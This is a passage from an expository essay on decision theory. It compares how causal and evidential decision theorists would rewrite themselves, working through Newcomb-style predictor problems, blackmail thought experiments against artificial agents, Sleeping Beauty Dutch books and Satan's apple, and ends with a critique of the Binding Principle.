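| Two boxes from the 6 p.m. predictor, one from the 8 p.m. predictor | 1,000,000*p* + 991,000 |
| One box from the 6 p.m. predictor, two from the 8 p.m. predictor | 1,000,000*p* + 11,000 |
| Two boxes from both predictors | 1,000,000*p* + 12,000 |

The second rule is best for any value of *p*, and Son of CDT follows it. The agent does not need to know that these particular problems are coming. The same general rule would make it cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a clone made after 7 p.m. but defect against one made before, even though the older clone also gained the power to rewrite itself at 7 p.m. and used it in the same way.

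The agent treats the two predictors differently only because the rewrite influences one forecast and not the other. Both predictors expect it to use the same algorithm when it plays at nine, so the different treatment doesn't reflect a difference in how much they know about it.

The split costs the agent a lot of money. The 6 p.m. predictor will very probably foresee that the successor takes both her boxes, so *p* is 0.01, and the successor can expect 10,000 + 991,000, or $1,001,000. If the agent's old code had led it to adopt a rule of one-boxing against everyone, *p* would have been 0.99, and the agent could have expected $1,980,000. A follower of CDT can accept both figures. At 7 p.m. it may be quite sure that *p* is 0.01, and may regret the code it started with, but it believes it cannot influence *p*.

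### Would it one-box against everyone?

Yudkowsky at first expected a neater result. *Timeless Decision Theory* argued that followers of CDT who thought about problems such as Newcomb's would switch to timeless decision theory if they could (as recalled in abramdemski, 2015, *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*). Timeless decision theory tells an agent to choose as if setting the result of the computation it is running, wherever else that computation takes place, so a follower would take one box from both predictors.

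A tempting argument for this view starts with an agent that follows CDT and values only paperclips. It will build whichever successor causes the most paperclips to exist. A successor that one-boxes against everyone collects nearly twice as much money as one that splits, and can buy more paperclips with it. On this argument, the agent should therefore build the one-boxer.

The argument is wrong about what the rewrite "causes", because it treats the 6 p.m. predictor's million as an effect of the rewrite, and under CDT it isn't one. An agent that reasoned "the predictor knows I will rewrite my code, so I had better rewrite it well" would already have given up CDT, and would have taken one box from her without any rewriting.

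The neater result holds if the agent has fewer options. If it can only keep CDT or adopt a theory that one-boxes against everyone, the second option is $978,000 better in the table, so CDT recommends it. CDT also recommends it if the exception for the 6 p.m. predictor would cost more than $1,000 to write. And if putting a successor in charge prompted her to read the new code and forecast again, her forecast would be an effect of the rewrite, and the successor would take one box from her too. Some of the disagreement probably comes from people assuming different sets of options. When the agent can choose any rule at no cost, and the 6 p.m. predictor doesn't forecast again, the split rule earns exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing against everyone.

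### A date or a causal boundary?

Soares and Fallenstein describe the successor as scoring well in problems that begin after time *t*, and Arbital's introduction sorts correlations by whether they formed before or after seven o'clock. Timing is only a rough guide, though, because CDT takes account of a forecast if the rewrite influences it, and the rewrite does not necessarily influence every forecast made after it.

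In another case, the predictor lives on a planet four light years away and has long had a copy of the agent's code. A month after the rewrite, she makes her forecast, fills a box or leaves it empty, and ships it to Earth. No news of the rewrite could have reached her, because nothing travels faster than light. The rewrite and the forecast are *space-like separated*, which means that no signal could travel from either one to the other. Son of CDT takes both boxes from her, just as it does from the 6 p.m. predictor, even though her forecast is later than the rewrite by an Earth calendar.

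Suppose two nearby predictors make the same forecast at the same moment. One works from a copy of the old code made at 6.59 p.m., and the other has watched the new code play a practice game at 7.30 p.m. Son of CDT takes two boxes from the first and one box from the second. Arbital's separate article *Son of CDT* therefore gives a better boundary, saying that the successor acts as if it controls only those things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation.

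Many predictors would fall on both sides of this boundary. Suppose one has an old copy of the code, but there is a chance *c* that she will also check the new version before she fills the box. If she checks, a rule of one-boxing gains $979,000 over a rule of two-boxing; if she doesn't, it loses $1,000. The rule is worth having if

$$979{,}000\,c > 1{,}000\,(1 - c)$$

which is true when *c* is above about 0.1%. So Son of CDT, despite its strange exception, would take one box from nearly any predictor who might be keeping up with it.

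### Bets on arithmetic

The description of the successor needs one more refinement, which abramdemski illustrates with a bet on mathematics. Sandy is an agent who carries out whichever policy looked best beforehand. Omega, a perfect predictor of her behaviour, offers her favourable bets on digits of pi so far along that neither of them can yet calculate them. Suppose Sandy wins $150 if a certain digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. At even chances, the bet is worth $25 to her. But Omega can't force her to pay, so it offers the bet only if it predicts she will pay when she loses.

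If the bet were on a coin, Sandy would pay, because her policy was to accept and honour the bet, and she still judges policies by the chances she assigned before the toss. With the digit, however, someone can eventually prove to her that it is odd. If she lets the proof change her calculation, she excludes the case in which she wins as mathematically impossible and counts only the $100 payment. She would then refuse to pay, and because Omega foresees this, it never offers her the bet.

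An agent choosing its successor would therefore want one that treats a proof like any other observation. The successor's policy would specify an action for each result that a calculation might give, and the successor would rank policies by how likely those results seemed at the time of the rewrite. The argument is informal. Its author admits that it leaves Sandy's decision procedure vague, and that Omega may be forcing a conclusion on her, since its predictions already depend on some view about what she would do if she lost. The argument also keeps CDT's causal restriction, so Sandy has a reason to make herself trustworthy only if the change affects what Omega predicts.

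### Blackmail

Son of CDT only misses out on a prize against the 6 p.m. predictor, but Soares and Fallenstein also describe cases in which an agent's way of choosing exposes it to threats.

In the *Counterfactual Blackmail* problem, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of its code and can use it to predict the agent's behaviour perfectly. Everyone knows she is honest. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. The virus stays dormant for a day after its release, and the agent can stop it only by sending her $100 million within that time. She hates risk, so she will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

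Once the virus is out, an agent that follows CDT pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus. She would not have done so if the agent were one that would refuse. Refusing is a good policy even if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she attacks agents that always refuse with probability *e*, they lose $150*e* million on average, which is less than the $100 million lost by an agent that always pays and is always attacked, as long as *e* is below two thirds.

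CDT can deal with this threat if the agent sees it coming. Before the theft, becoming an agent that refuses to pay would cause the researcher to hold back, so CDT recommends the change, even at a price of nearly $100 million. Son of CDT refuses to pay if the researcher steals its code after the change.

*Retro Blackmail* changes the timing. The researcher now has the code the agent first ran on. After the theft, but before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent can patch itself so that it will refuse to pay. She knows this, and uses the original code to work out whether the agent will accept the patch and what it will then do.

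An agent whose original code led it to accept the patch would lose nothing, since the researcher would see that there was no money to be had. But consider the choice as CDT presents it. The researcher's decision depends on what she derives from the old code, and the agent can do nothing about that now. The possible results, in millions of dollars, are these:

| | She releases the virus | She does not |
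|---|---|---|
| Stay unpatched, and pay if asked | −100 | 0 |
| Accept the patch, and refuse if asked | −150 | 0 |

If *k* is the agent's credence that the researcher will release the virus, staying unpatched is worth −100*k* and accepting the patch is worth −150*k*, in millions of dollars. By this reckoning the patch can't help and may cost another $50 million, so the agent turns it down. The model agent in the researcher's calculation starts from the same code and turns it down for the same reason, so the researcher releases the virus and collects her $100 million.

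An earlier chance to patch itself would not help the agent. Even if someone offered the patch before the theft, the researcher would still work from the original version, which the patch would not affect. The agent chooses its successor by the causal effects of that choice, and it can only choose after it has begun to run, when its original code is already in the past. This is why a CDT agent would never choose a successor that refuses to pay. A human designer who followed CDT could avoid the problem by writing code that refuses from the start, since the theft would come after her decision, but she would need to foresee the threat. She would also lose this advantage if the researcher worked from a model of *her*.

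The agent may even pay to stay vulnerable. If it is certain that the model in the researcher's calculation will reject the patch, then *k* is 1 and the patch is $50 million worse for the agent than no patch. Soares and Fallenstein note that it would be willing to pay $49 million to prevent the patch. It would then give the researcher another $100 million and end up $149 million poorer, whereas an agent whose original code led it to accept the patch would have lost nothing. A less certain agent would pay less. At a *k* of 60%, for example, avoiding the patch is worth $30 million.

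All this depends on the agent's present choice having no causal effect on the researcher's forecast. Suppose there is a chance *c* that she will look at the current code before she acts, and that otherwise she will certainly release the virus. The patch then saves $100 million if she looks and costs $50 million if she doesn't, so CDT recommends it when *c* is above one third. An agent that could show her the patch would have no difficulty. The example works only for a fairly unusual kind of blackmailer, one who can't or won't look at what the agent has become.

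The separation can also fail because the agent is unsure where it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) applies *anthropics*, the study of how to reason when one doesn't know which observer one is, to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor makes her forecast by simulating the agent, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is real or simulated. A simulated agent's choice causes the predictor to fill or not to fill box B. One-boxing therefore gains $1,000,000 if the agent is simulated and loses $1,000 if it is real. With an even chance of each, the expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000, or $499,500, so CDT recommends it without the agent having to rewrite itself.

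The same reasoning could protect an agent from Retro Blackmail. If the agent thinks there is more than a one in three chance that it is the researcher's simulation, it expects better effects from accepting the patch, even if it assumes that its counterpart will reject it. This requires a simulated agent to care about the real one's money. It also seems to require the researcher to run the agent's code rather than reason about it from outside, although the 2024 paper suggests that an agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even then. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that accepts the patch without needing this uncertainty, which is one aim of updateless and functional theories.

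### Why the successor keeps itself

CDT recommends its own replacement, but Son of CDT does not. Suppose the successor built at 7 p.m. gets a chance to rewrite itself at 8.30 p.m., half an hour before it plays the two predictors. It still ranks policies by their expected utility as CDT reckoned it at 7 p.m., and it is following a policy *s* that came top. Let *s′* be any policy it could switch to at 8.30 p.m. Following *s* until then and *s′* afterwards is itself a policy that the original agent could have chosen at 7 p.m. Hence

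$$EU_{7}(s\text{, then } s') \le EU_{7}(s)$$

and the switch can at best produce a tie.

An agent that had kept CDT until 8.30 p.m. would set its boundary at that time instead of at 7 p.m. It could no longer influence the predictor who copied its code at 8 p.m., so it would adopt a rule of taking both boxes from her too, and count this as a gain of $1,000. Son of CDT rejects that rule because, judged from 7 p.m., it loses $979,000. It also won't move its boundary back to 5 p.m., because it would then take one box from the 6 p.m. predictor, which loses $1,000 when judged from 7 p.m. Any further agents it builds will keep the 7 p.m. boundary, as Arbital points out.

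Son of CDT is therefore self-recommending by its own standard. It is dynamically consistent, since at nine o'clock it still prefers the acts it planned at seven. It is also reflectively consistent if nobody rewards or punishes agents for the procedure itself, and reflectively stable if equivalent rules count as the same rule. Yet it still pays the retro blackmailer, so an agent can endorse its own way of deciding and do badly by following it.

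The boundary's position is an accident of the agent's history. Suppose two agents follow CDT and have the same values and beliefs about the world, but one can first rewrite itself at 5 p.m. and the other at 7 p.m. If a predictor copies both agents' code at 6 p.m., the successor built at 5 p.m. will take one box from her, and the successor built at 7 p.m. will take both. Each successor will regard the other's rule as a mistake and have no reason to change its own.

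## Would an evidential decision theorist also change itself?

A follower of EDT takes only box B in the standard Newcomb problem because, as Isaacs and Levinstein note in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, one-boxing is strong evidence that she will get the million. On Monday she would expect $990,000 with or without a binding device, so she would pay nothing for one. She also cooperates with an exact copy of herself, no matter when the copy was made, because her choice is evidence about the copy's choice.

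EDT gets into trouble when the agent learns something first and then chooses.

### Transparent boxes

Gibbard and Harper changed Newcomb's problem only by making both boxes transparent, so the agent sees what they contain before she chooses. Her choice is therefore no longer evidence about what is in B. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever she sees, so EDT recommends it, just as CDT does. The predictor foresees this, so the agent usually finds B empty and leaves with $1,000.

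Before she sees the boxes, she can compare two policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time,

$$EU(\text{one box, whatever I see}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{both boxes, whatever I see}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

These figures led EDT to recommend one-boxing when B was opaque. At this point she would pay any fee below $979,000 for a device that made her take one box. Meacham uses this case to show that EDT is not self-recommending.

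Unlike the weather forecast in the umbrella example, what the agent sees here depends on what she would do if she saw it. Her policy is evidence about which situation she will face, but once she sees which one she is in, that evidence no longer affects her choice under EDT.

### Ten bets on baseball

In the transparent-box problem, followers of CDT do just as badly. Arntzenius published a case in 2008, which Meacham retells, where they do better. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. The agent must bet on every game, at these stakes:

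| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

A bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2, or $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, since nothing he tells her changes what her bet can cause. She backs the Yankees ten times and expects to finish $7 ahead. If the predictor tells a follower of EDT that she will win her bet, she would gain $1 by backing the Yankees and $2 by backing the Red Sox. If he tells her that she will lose, she would lose $2 on the Yankees but only $1 on the Red Sox. She therefore backs the Red Sox either way. Over ten bets, she can expect to win once and lose nine times, which leaves her $7 down.

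Until the predictor speaks, her bet is no evidence about the game. Once she knows that she will win her bet, the team she backs must be the team that wins, so backing the Red Sox becomes evidence that the Red Sox will win. But they still win only one game in ten. Before the series starts, EDT ranks a policy of backing the Yankees $14 above the policy she will follow. She would pay nearly that much to bind herself to that policy, or to avoid hearing the predictor, because without the predictor's information she would back the Yankees.

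### A rumour and a demand for money

Soares and Fallenstein turn this weakness into a way of extracting money. In their *Evidential Blackmail* problem, an artificial agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher, who has the agent's code and can predict its behaviour perfectly, finds out whether there will be a scandal. She sends the agent a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay when it gets the message, or there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. The message includes this rule but not which case is true.

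Suppose the message arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. EDT recommends paying. Before any message arrives, however, the agent can work out what each policy costs:

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Message arrives; loses $100 million | No message; loses $150 million | 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 |
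| Refuse if asked | No message; loses nothing | Message arrives; loses $150 million | 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 |

The scandal is equally likely under both policies. An agent with a policy of paying loses $99.6 million on average and gets only good news in return, so EDT would recommend paying almost that much in advance to be bound to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same problem using a house that may have termites, and call it *XOR Blackmail*, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

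A CDT follower refuses to pay because paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. But EDT does as badly as CDT against the researcher with the virus, because once the virus is out, paying is better news than refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT followers, like CDT followers, would pay beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse.

### Would more self-knowledge help?

An evidentialist might defend paying by considering only agents that have received the researcher's message. Among them, payers lose $100 million and refusers lose $150 million. But under the researcher's rule, about 996 in a thousand payers get a message, compared with about four in a thousand refusers, and those four were going to lose $150 million whatever they did.

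The philosopher Ellery Eells offered a different defence of EDT, the *tickle defence*. It applies to cases such as the chewing-gum story, where EDT seems to recommend abstaining because chewing is a sign of the deadly gene. The gene makes people chew by making them fond of gum, and a person can notice this fondness (the "tickle") before she decides. Her fondness is already evidence that she has the gene. Among people who are equally fond of gum, chewing is no further sign of it, so EDT permits her to chew. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence for a similar case about smoking, which they consider unfair to EDT and too confused to be worth using.

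However, Yudkowsky and Soares note that this defence produces a version of EDT that also recommends taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. A follower of that version would want the Monday device as much as a follower of CDT does. Khan (2023) reports in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that critics think the older attempts to reconcile EDT with CDT failed, but that Huttegger has more recently reconciled their recommendations through a theory of how agents deliberate. If he has succeeded, EDT fails in Newcomb's problem just as CDT does.

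The tickle defence does not help against the blackmailer. It works when the act and the bad news have a common cause that the agent can detect in itself. The scandal and the payment have no common cause. They become related only when the message arrives, because of the researcher's rule for sending it. The agent may know its own desires and code perfectly, but if it refuses to pay, it must still conclude that there is a scandal.

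Ratification fails as well, according to Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose the agent has settled on paying. It now expects no scandal, but it knows there would be one if it refused after all. Paying still looks better by $50 million, so paying is ratifiable. Refusing isn't, because an agent that has settled on refusing would still expect to lose less by paying.

This argument works only if the researcher predicts what the agent actually does, even when it fails to carry out its decision. If she predicted only the decision, an agent that had decided to pay could be certain that there was no scandal. Refusing by accident would then cost it nothing, so paying would no longer be ratifiable. Soares and Fallenstein's perfect predictor meets this condition, but a less capable blackmailer might not.

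An EDT agent that was certain it would refuse would be safe, because EDT cannot evaluate an act with probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, following Joyce, that EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice if its followers do well only when someone else has identified the best act and convinced them they will choose it.

### A sure loss without a predictor

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, finds a similar failure in a case with no predictor. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, someone puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday and tosses a fair coin. She wakes on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if tails. On Tuesday she does not remember Monday. "Halfers" think her credence in heads when she wakes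 should be 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3.

Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty is offered a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes, she is offered another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer who follows CDT regards both bets as fair. If she takes every bet, she loses 5 on heads (−15 + 10) and 5 on tails, when she wakes twice (15 − 20). A halfer who follows EDT declines the waking bet. She treats accepting it once as evidence that she accepts it at every waking, so she values it at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20, or −5. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that evidentialist halfers are immune to a wide range of such books. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of the halfer position, argues that Beauty should not follow CDT.

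Evidentialist thirders already had a problem. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Beauty chooses "left" or "right" whenever she wakes. Left pays 5 on heads, and right pays 2 at each waking on tails. On Sunday, left is worth 2.5 and right is worth 2. But when she wakes, she values left at 1/3 × 5 and right at 2/3 × 2 × 2, so she chooses right. She has counted the two tails wakings twice, first in her credence and then in her estimate of the payoff.

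Conitzer's own case works against both halfers and thirders. Beauty now wakes on both days. One coin decides whether her Monday room is white or black. A second coin decides whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins 22 if the second coin lands "grey" and loses 20 if it lands "opposite". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can take a bet that wins 9 on "opposite" and loses 24 on "grey".

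Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three possibilities remain, and they are equally likely: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. So her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. CDT values the waking bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24, or −2, and recommends declining. For EDT, accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in a black one, since the two situations are perfectly symmetrical. The bet is then worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24, or 4, so she takes it. These are her results:

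| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Waking bets | −24 | +9 + 9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

On Sunday, EDT favors Beauty declining the waking bet, because a policy of accepting it has an expected value of 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24, or −3. Seeing the white room misleads her in the same way as the blackmailer's message. It rules out the sequence of a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday, the only sequence in which accepting the bet in a black room loses money. Briggs's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes.

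An evidentialist can block the argument by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. With these stakes, the bet is attractive only if accepting it in a white room raises the probability that she accepts it in a black room by more than a third. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) includes this denial in one of its definitions, where an evidentialist agent supposes that she would choose the same way wherever she has exactly the same information, and holds her choices everywhere else fixed. Conitzer finds the denial unreasonable. If we see Kim treat the person on her left kindly, we also expect her to be kind to someone on her right. We could even stipulate that a brain examination has shown that room colour doesn't influence how Beauty decides.

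Beauty's memory loss is a better excuse, since Meacham excludes agents who expect to forget things. Conitzer answers with a version where two psychological twins wake in separate rooms and bet from a shared account. Neither forgets anything, but together they still lose 2 for certain. He admits that a sure loss to a pair is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss to one person. He also allows that an evidentialist might restrict EDT to cases where acts are evidence about the environment, such as a brain lesion, though he doubts that this would be coherent.

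Some philosophers reject this kind of test. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni is sceptical of Dutch books whose bets come at different times, because he thinks a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions that make EDT and CDT dynamically inconsistent, any theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is also dynamically inconsistent.

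### What EDT would turn itself into

Soares and Fallenstein think EDT is unstable under self-modification for reasons similar to CDT's, and its successor has a similar form. An agent that follows EDT and can rewrite itself at time *t* will choose the policy *s* that maximises

$$EU_t(s) = \sum_{w} cr_t(w \mid \text{I adopt } s \text{ at } t)\cdot u(w)$$

Like Son of CDT, the successor keeps judging policies by the agent's beliefs at *t*, whatever it later observes, and has no reason to replace itself. If the change comes early enough, the successor takes only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, bets on the Yankees, refuses to pay the blackmailer and declines the bet Sleeping Beauty is offered when she wakes.

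This formula differs from the one for Son of CDT only in the weights, but the difference matters for links that existed before the change. Son of CDT takes both boxes from the predictor who copied the agent's code at 6 p.m., an hour before the rewrite. For an EDT agent, adopting a one-boxing rule is evidence that this predictor foresaw one-boxing, so its successor one-boxes with her as well as with the 8 p.m. predictor. The successor expects $1,980,000 in total, against $1,001,000 for Son of CDT. It is also protected from the retro blackmailer, who works from the original code, because accepting the patch is evidence that her model of the agent accepts it too.

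| Situation after the change | Son of CDT | Successor of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor used the old code; agent had not seen the boxes before the change | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Clone made before the change, with the same chance to rewrite itself | Defects | Cooperates |
| Retro Blackmail | Pays | Refuses |
| Evidential Blackmail, message arrives after the change | Refuses | Refuses |
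| Evidential Blackmail, message arrived before the change | Refuses | Pays |

Although EDT's successor still cooperates with old copies, it may refuse to cooperate with agents that resemble it far more closely than its parent did. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example. Alice and Bob each build a machine that can pay $1 to send the other person $10. Alice can build one that always refuses, or one that chooses by what its own choice indicates about other machines like it. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build the second kind. If both build the second kind, the two machines will almost certainly act alike. Alice's machine would therefore value paying at 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, so it would pay.

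But Alice follows EDT and thinks her choice of machine is no evidence of what Bob builds or what his machine does. If *q* is her credence that Bob's machine will pay, the machine that pays is worth 10*q* − 1 to her and the one that refuses is worth 10*q*, so she builds the one that refuses. Finnveden suspects that, in general, an EDT agent's successor acts on the correlations the agent had when it made the change and ignores those the successor itself acquires. The successor therefore differs from an "updateless" version of EDT, which would choose by what its own policy is evidence for, judged from the same starting beliefs. Finnveden assumes that nobody observes or predicts anyone else's choice. If Alice and Bob could inspect each other's machines, Alice would do much better to build the one that might pay.

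The successor may still need to find out what its parent's correlations were. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to give $3 to one of the others. Alice's choice raises the probability that Bob makes the matching choice by 0.5, Bob's does the same for Carol, and Carol's does the same for Alice. Nobody's choice is evidence about the remaining person. Alice should give to Carol, because Bob's matching choice is to give to Alice. Her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1, or $0.50.

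Now suppose that each of these links is actually either perfect or absent, with equal probability, and that Alice can pay $0.10 to learn about one of them. If she gives only when her own link to Bob is real, her gain falls to $0.15, because Bob will then give only when his link to Carol is real. If she gives only when Carol's link to her is real, her gain rises to $0.90, because Bob will then give whenever Alice's link to him is real, which covers every case where her choice is evidence about his. So EDT recommends investigating whose choices were evidence about one's own. But the investigator must avoid learning her own choice, because once she knows it, nobody else's choice can be evidence about it.

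An EDT agent's successor is thus limited by what the agent already knew when choosing it, whereas Son of CDT depends on what the CDT agent could still influence. Meacham describes an extreme version of the transparent-box problem, in which the agent has known the contents of both boxes since she first had any beliefs. If box B is empty, she never expected one-boxing to make her rich, so EDT never recommends that she bind herself or adopt another rule, and she leaves with $1,000.

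## Is a theory to blame if its followers do badly only when they cannot bind themselves?

A follower of EDT who could bind herself before looking into the transparent boxes would usually leave with a million dollars. A follower of CDT would too, if she could bind herself before the forecast in the ordinary Newcomb problem. A defender of either theory can therefore say that the theory is fine and its followers merely lack a useful ability. Arntzenius and colleagues developed this defence for a case with no predictor.

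### Satan's apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers Eve the first piece in one minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered them all within two minutes. Eve may take any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Meacham supposes that the first piece is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4 and so on, and that losing the Garden is worth −10.

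Suppose Eve believes that what she does about one piece has no bearing on what she does about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, she will lose the Garden anyway, and the first piece adds 1/2. If she isn't, she will keep the Garden anyway, and the first piece still adds 1/2. So she takes it. The same argument applies to every later piece, and her total is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) - 10 = 1 - 10 = -9$$

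Refusing every piece would have left Eve at 0, nine units better off. Stopping after *n* pieces would have given her 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is nearly the whole apple once *n* is about ten. CDT and EDT both leave her at −9. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares her position to that of someone with circular preferences, who will pay for one exchange after another until they are back where they started. Eve is open to similar exploitation, although her preferences have no obvious defect.

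If Eve had to choose all her pieces at once, she could avoid the trouble by asking for, say, the first million. No choice would be best, since one more piece is always an improvement, but plenty would be good. Satan might object that she should ask for all the pieces, because each is worth taking whatever else she takes. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this inference is sound only when the number of combinations is finite. One combination must then be at least as good as any other, and it can't leave out a piece that would improve it. With infinitely many combinations, there may be no best one.

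When Eve decides piece by piece, a plan to stop after a million pieces helps only if it is irrevocable. Otherwise she will reach the next piece, see that it is worth having and that taking it won't make her take any others, and change her mind. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires Eve to get herself thrown out.

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, who each decide about one piece and care only about her. Advisor 37 can't influence the others, so he does best by Eve if he takes piece 37. The others correctly reason the same way, and together they ruin her. If advisor 37 thought he resembled his colleagues, his refusal would be evidence that they refuse too, and EDT would count that as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, reject that reasoning.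 In their view, an agent who makes every choice rationally is beyond criticism, and Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalizes this verdict into what he calls the *Binding Principle*: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this was their position.

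Eve would need more than willpower to save herself. At each offer, she would need an extra option that led straight to the outcome of taking exactly 100 pieces, or any other number she chose. The commitment would also have to be close to unbreakable. If she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece despite her commitment, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

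If they can bind themselves, Eve stops in time, and a follower of EDT avoids losses in the transparent-box and baseball-bet cases. Meacham concludes that if we consider only agents who can bind themselves, CDT and EDT are both self-recommending in the cases that caused trouble.

However, some agents do badly even when they can bind themselves. Suppose Newcomb's predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. A follower of CDT can never influence it, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000, even if every binding act is available to her. CDT still endorses itself in this case, because it never ranks one-boxing higher during her life. But a lack of binding acts doesn't explain her low payoff, so the principle doesn't protect CDT from the "why ain'cha rich" argument, which favours EDT because its followers get the million.

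The principle would also excuse CDT in a case that Meacham takes from Reed Richter and calls *Dithering in Damascus*. The man who has an appointment with Death is now in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from each. Night falls in five hours, and if he isn't in a city by then, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in town. He is tired and thirsty, and he chooses his direction afresh at every step. After a few steps towards Aleppo, he is more confident that he will end up there, and so that Death is waiting there. Damascus then looks better, so he turns round. He goes back and forth until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city.

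Meacham supposes that each step carries some chance of further involuntary steps in a random direction, so a step towards Aleppo makes the man more likely to end up there. This explains why a few steps change his mind even though he can foresee that he will turn round. The shifting advice made no difference to his chances in the original Damascus problem, but here it makes him lose four hours that he could have spent in a tavern. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there.

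### Does the excuse work?

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. He argues that adding binding acts to a decision problem makes it a different problem. A defender who points out that Eve would have been all right if she could have bound herself is therefore only saying that she would have been all right in another situation. That doesn't make it less troubling that the theory leads her to disaster in this one.

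Meacham compares the principle with a similar defence of CDT in Death in Damascus, which appeals to *mixed acts*, such as letting an unpredictable coin choose the city. On this defence, CDT's unstable advice doesn't count against it, because it arises only for people without such a coin. Meacham finds this implausible. A coin would help, but so would omniscience, and nobody thinks we may ignore a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

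The same point is starker with an invented theory on which people should maximise expected utility until their fortieth birthday and minimise it from then on. Anyone who could bind herself would do so before turning forty, and her later life would go well. The theory therefore has terrible results only for people who can't bind themselves, and under the Binding Principle those results wouldn't count against it. Adam Elga noticed a related loophole, a rule of maximising expected utility if one can bind oneself and minimising it if one can't. Meacham suggests closing it by applying the principle only to rules that depend only on the agent's current credences, utilities and options. But the birthday rule meets this condition, because an agent's credences include her opinion about her age.

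Meacham does accept a weaker claim, which he calls "ought implies can". We shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result if *no* theory could avoid that result without binding. This doesn't excuse CDT or EDT in Eve's case, because some theories would save her without binding. One is Meacham's own "cohesive" theory, under which an agent does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start.

The weaker claim excuses very little, because somebody can write a rule to avoid almost any bad result. "Never eat apples" would keep Eve in the Garden. The woman who will forget that a coin landed heads would do better with a rule of always betting on heads, yet Meacham himself doesn't blame CDT or EDT for her loss. So a rule must not only avoid the disaster but also give defensible advice at each step, and any rule that saves Eve must let her refuse a piece of apple that she would enjoy and that,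 as far as she can tell, would do her no harm.

Arntzenius and colleagues may not need the general principle anyway. Their best evidence is the row of advisors, each of whom seems to choose correctly. The birthday rule has no such support, since its advice to a woman of 41 is bad in itself. If that is the relevant difference, whether the separate choices that led to an agent's loss were right matters more than whether she could have bound herself. Critics of CDT have since built cases that test those choices with only two decisions.

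### Newcomb insurance

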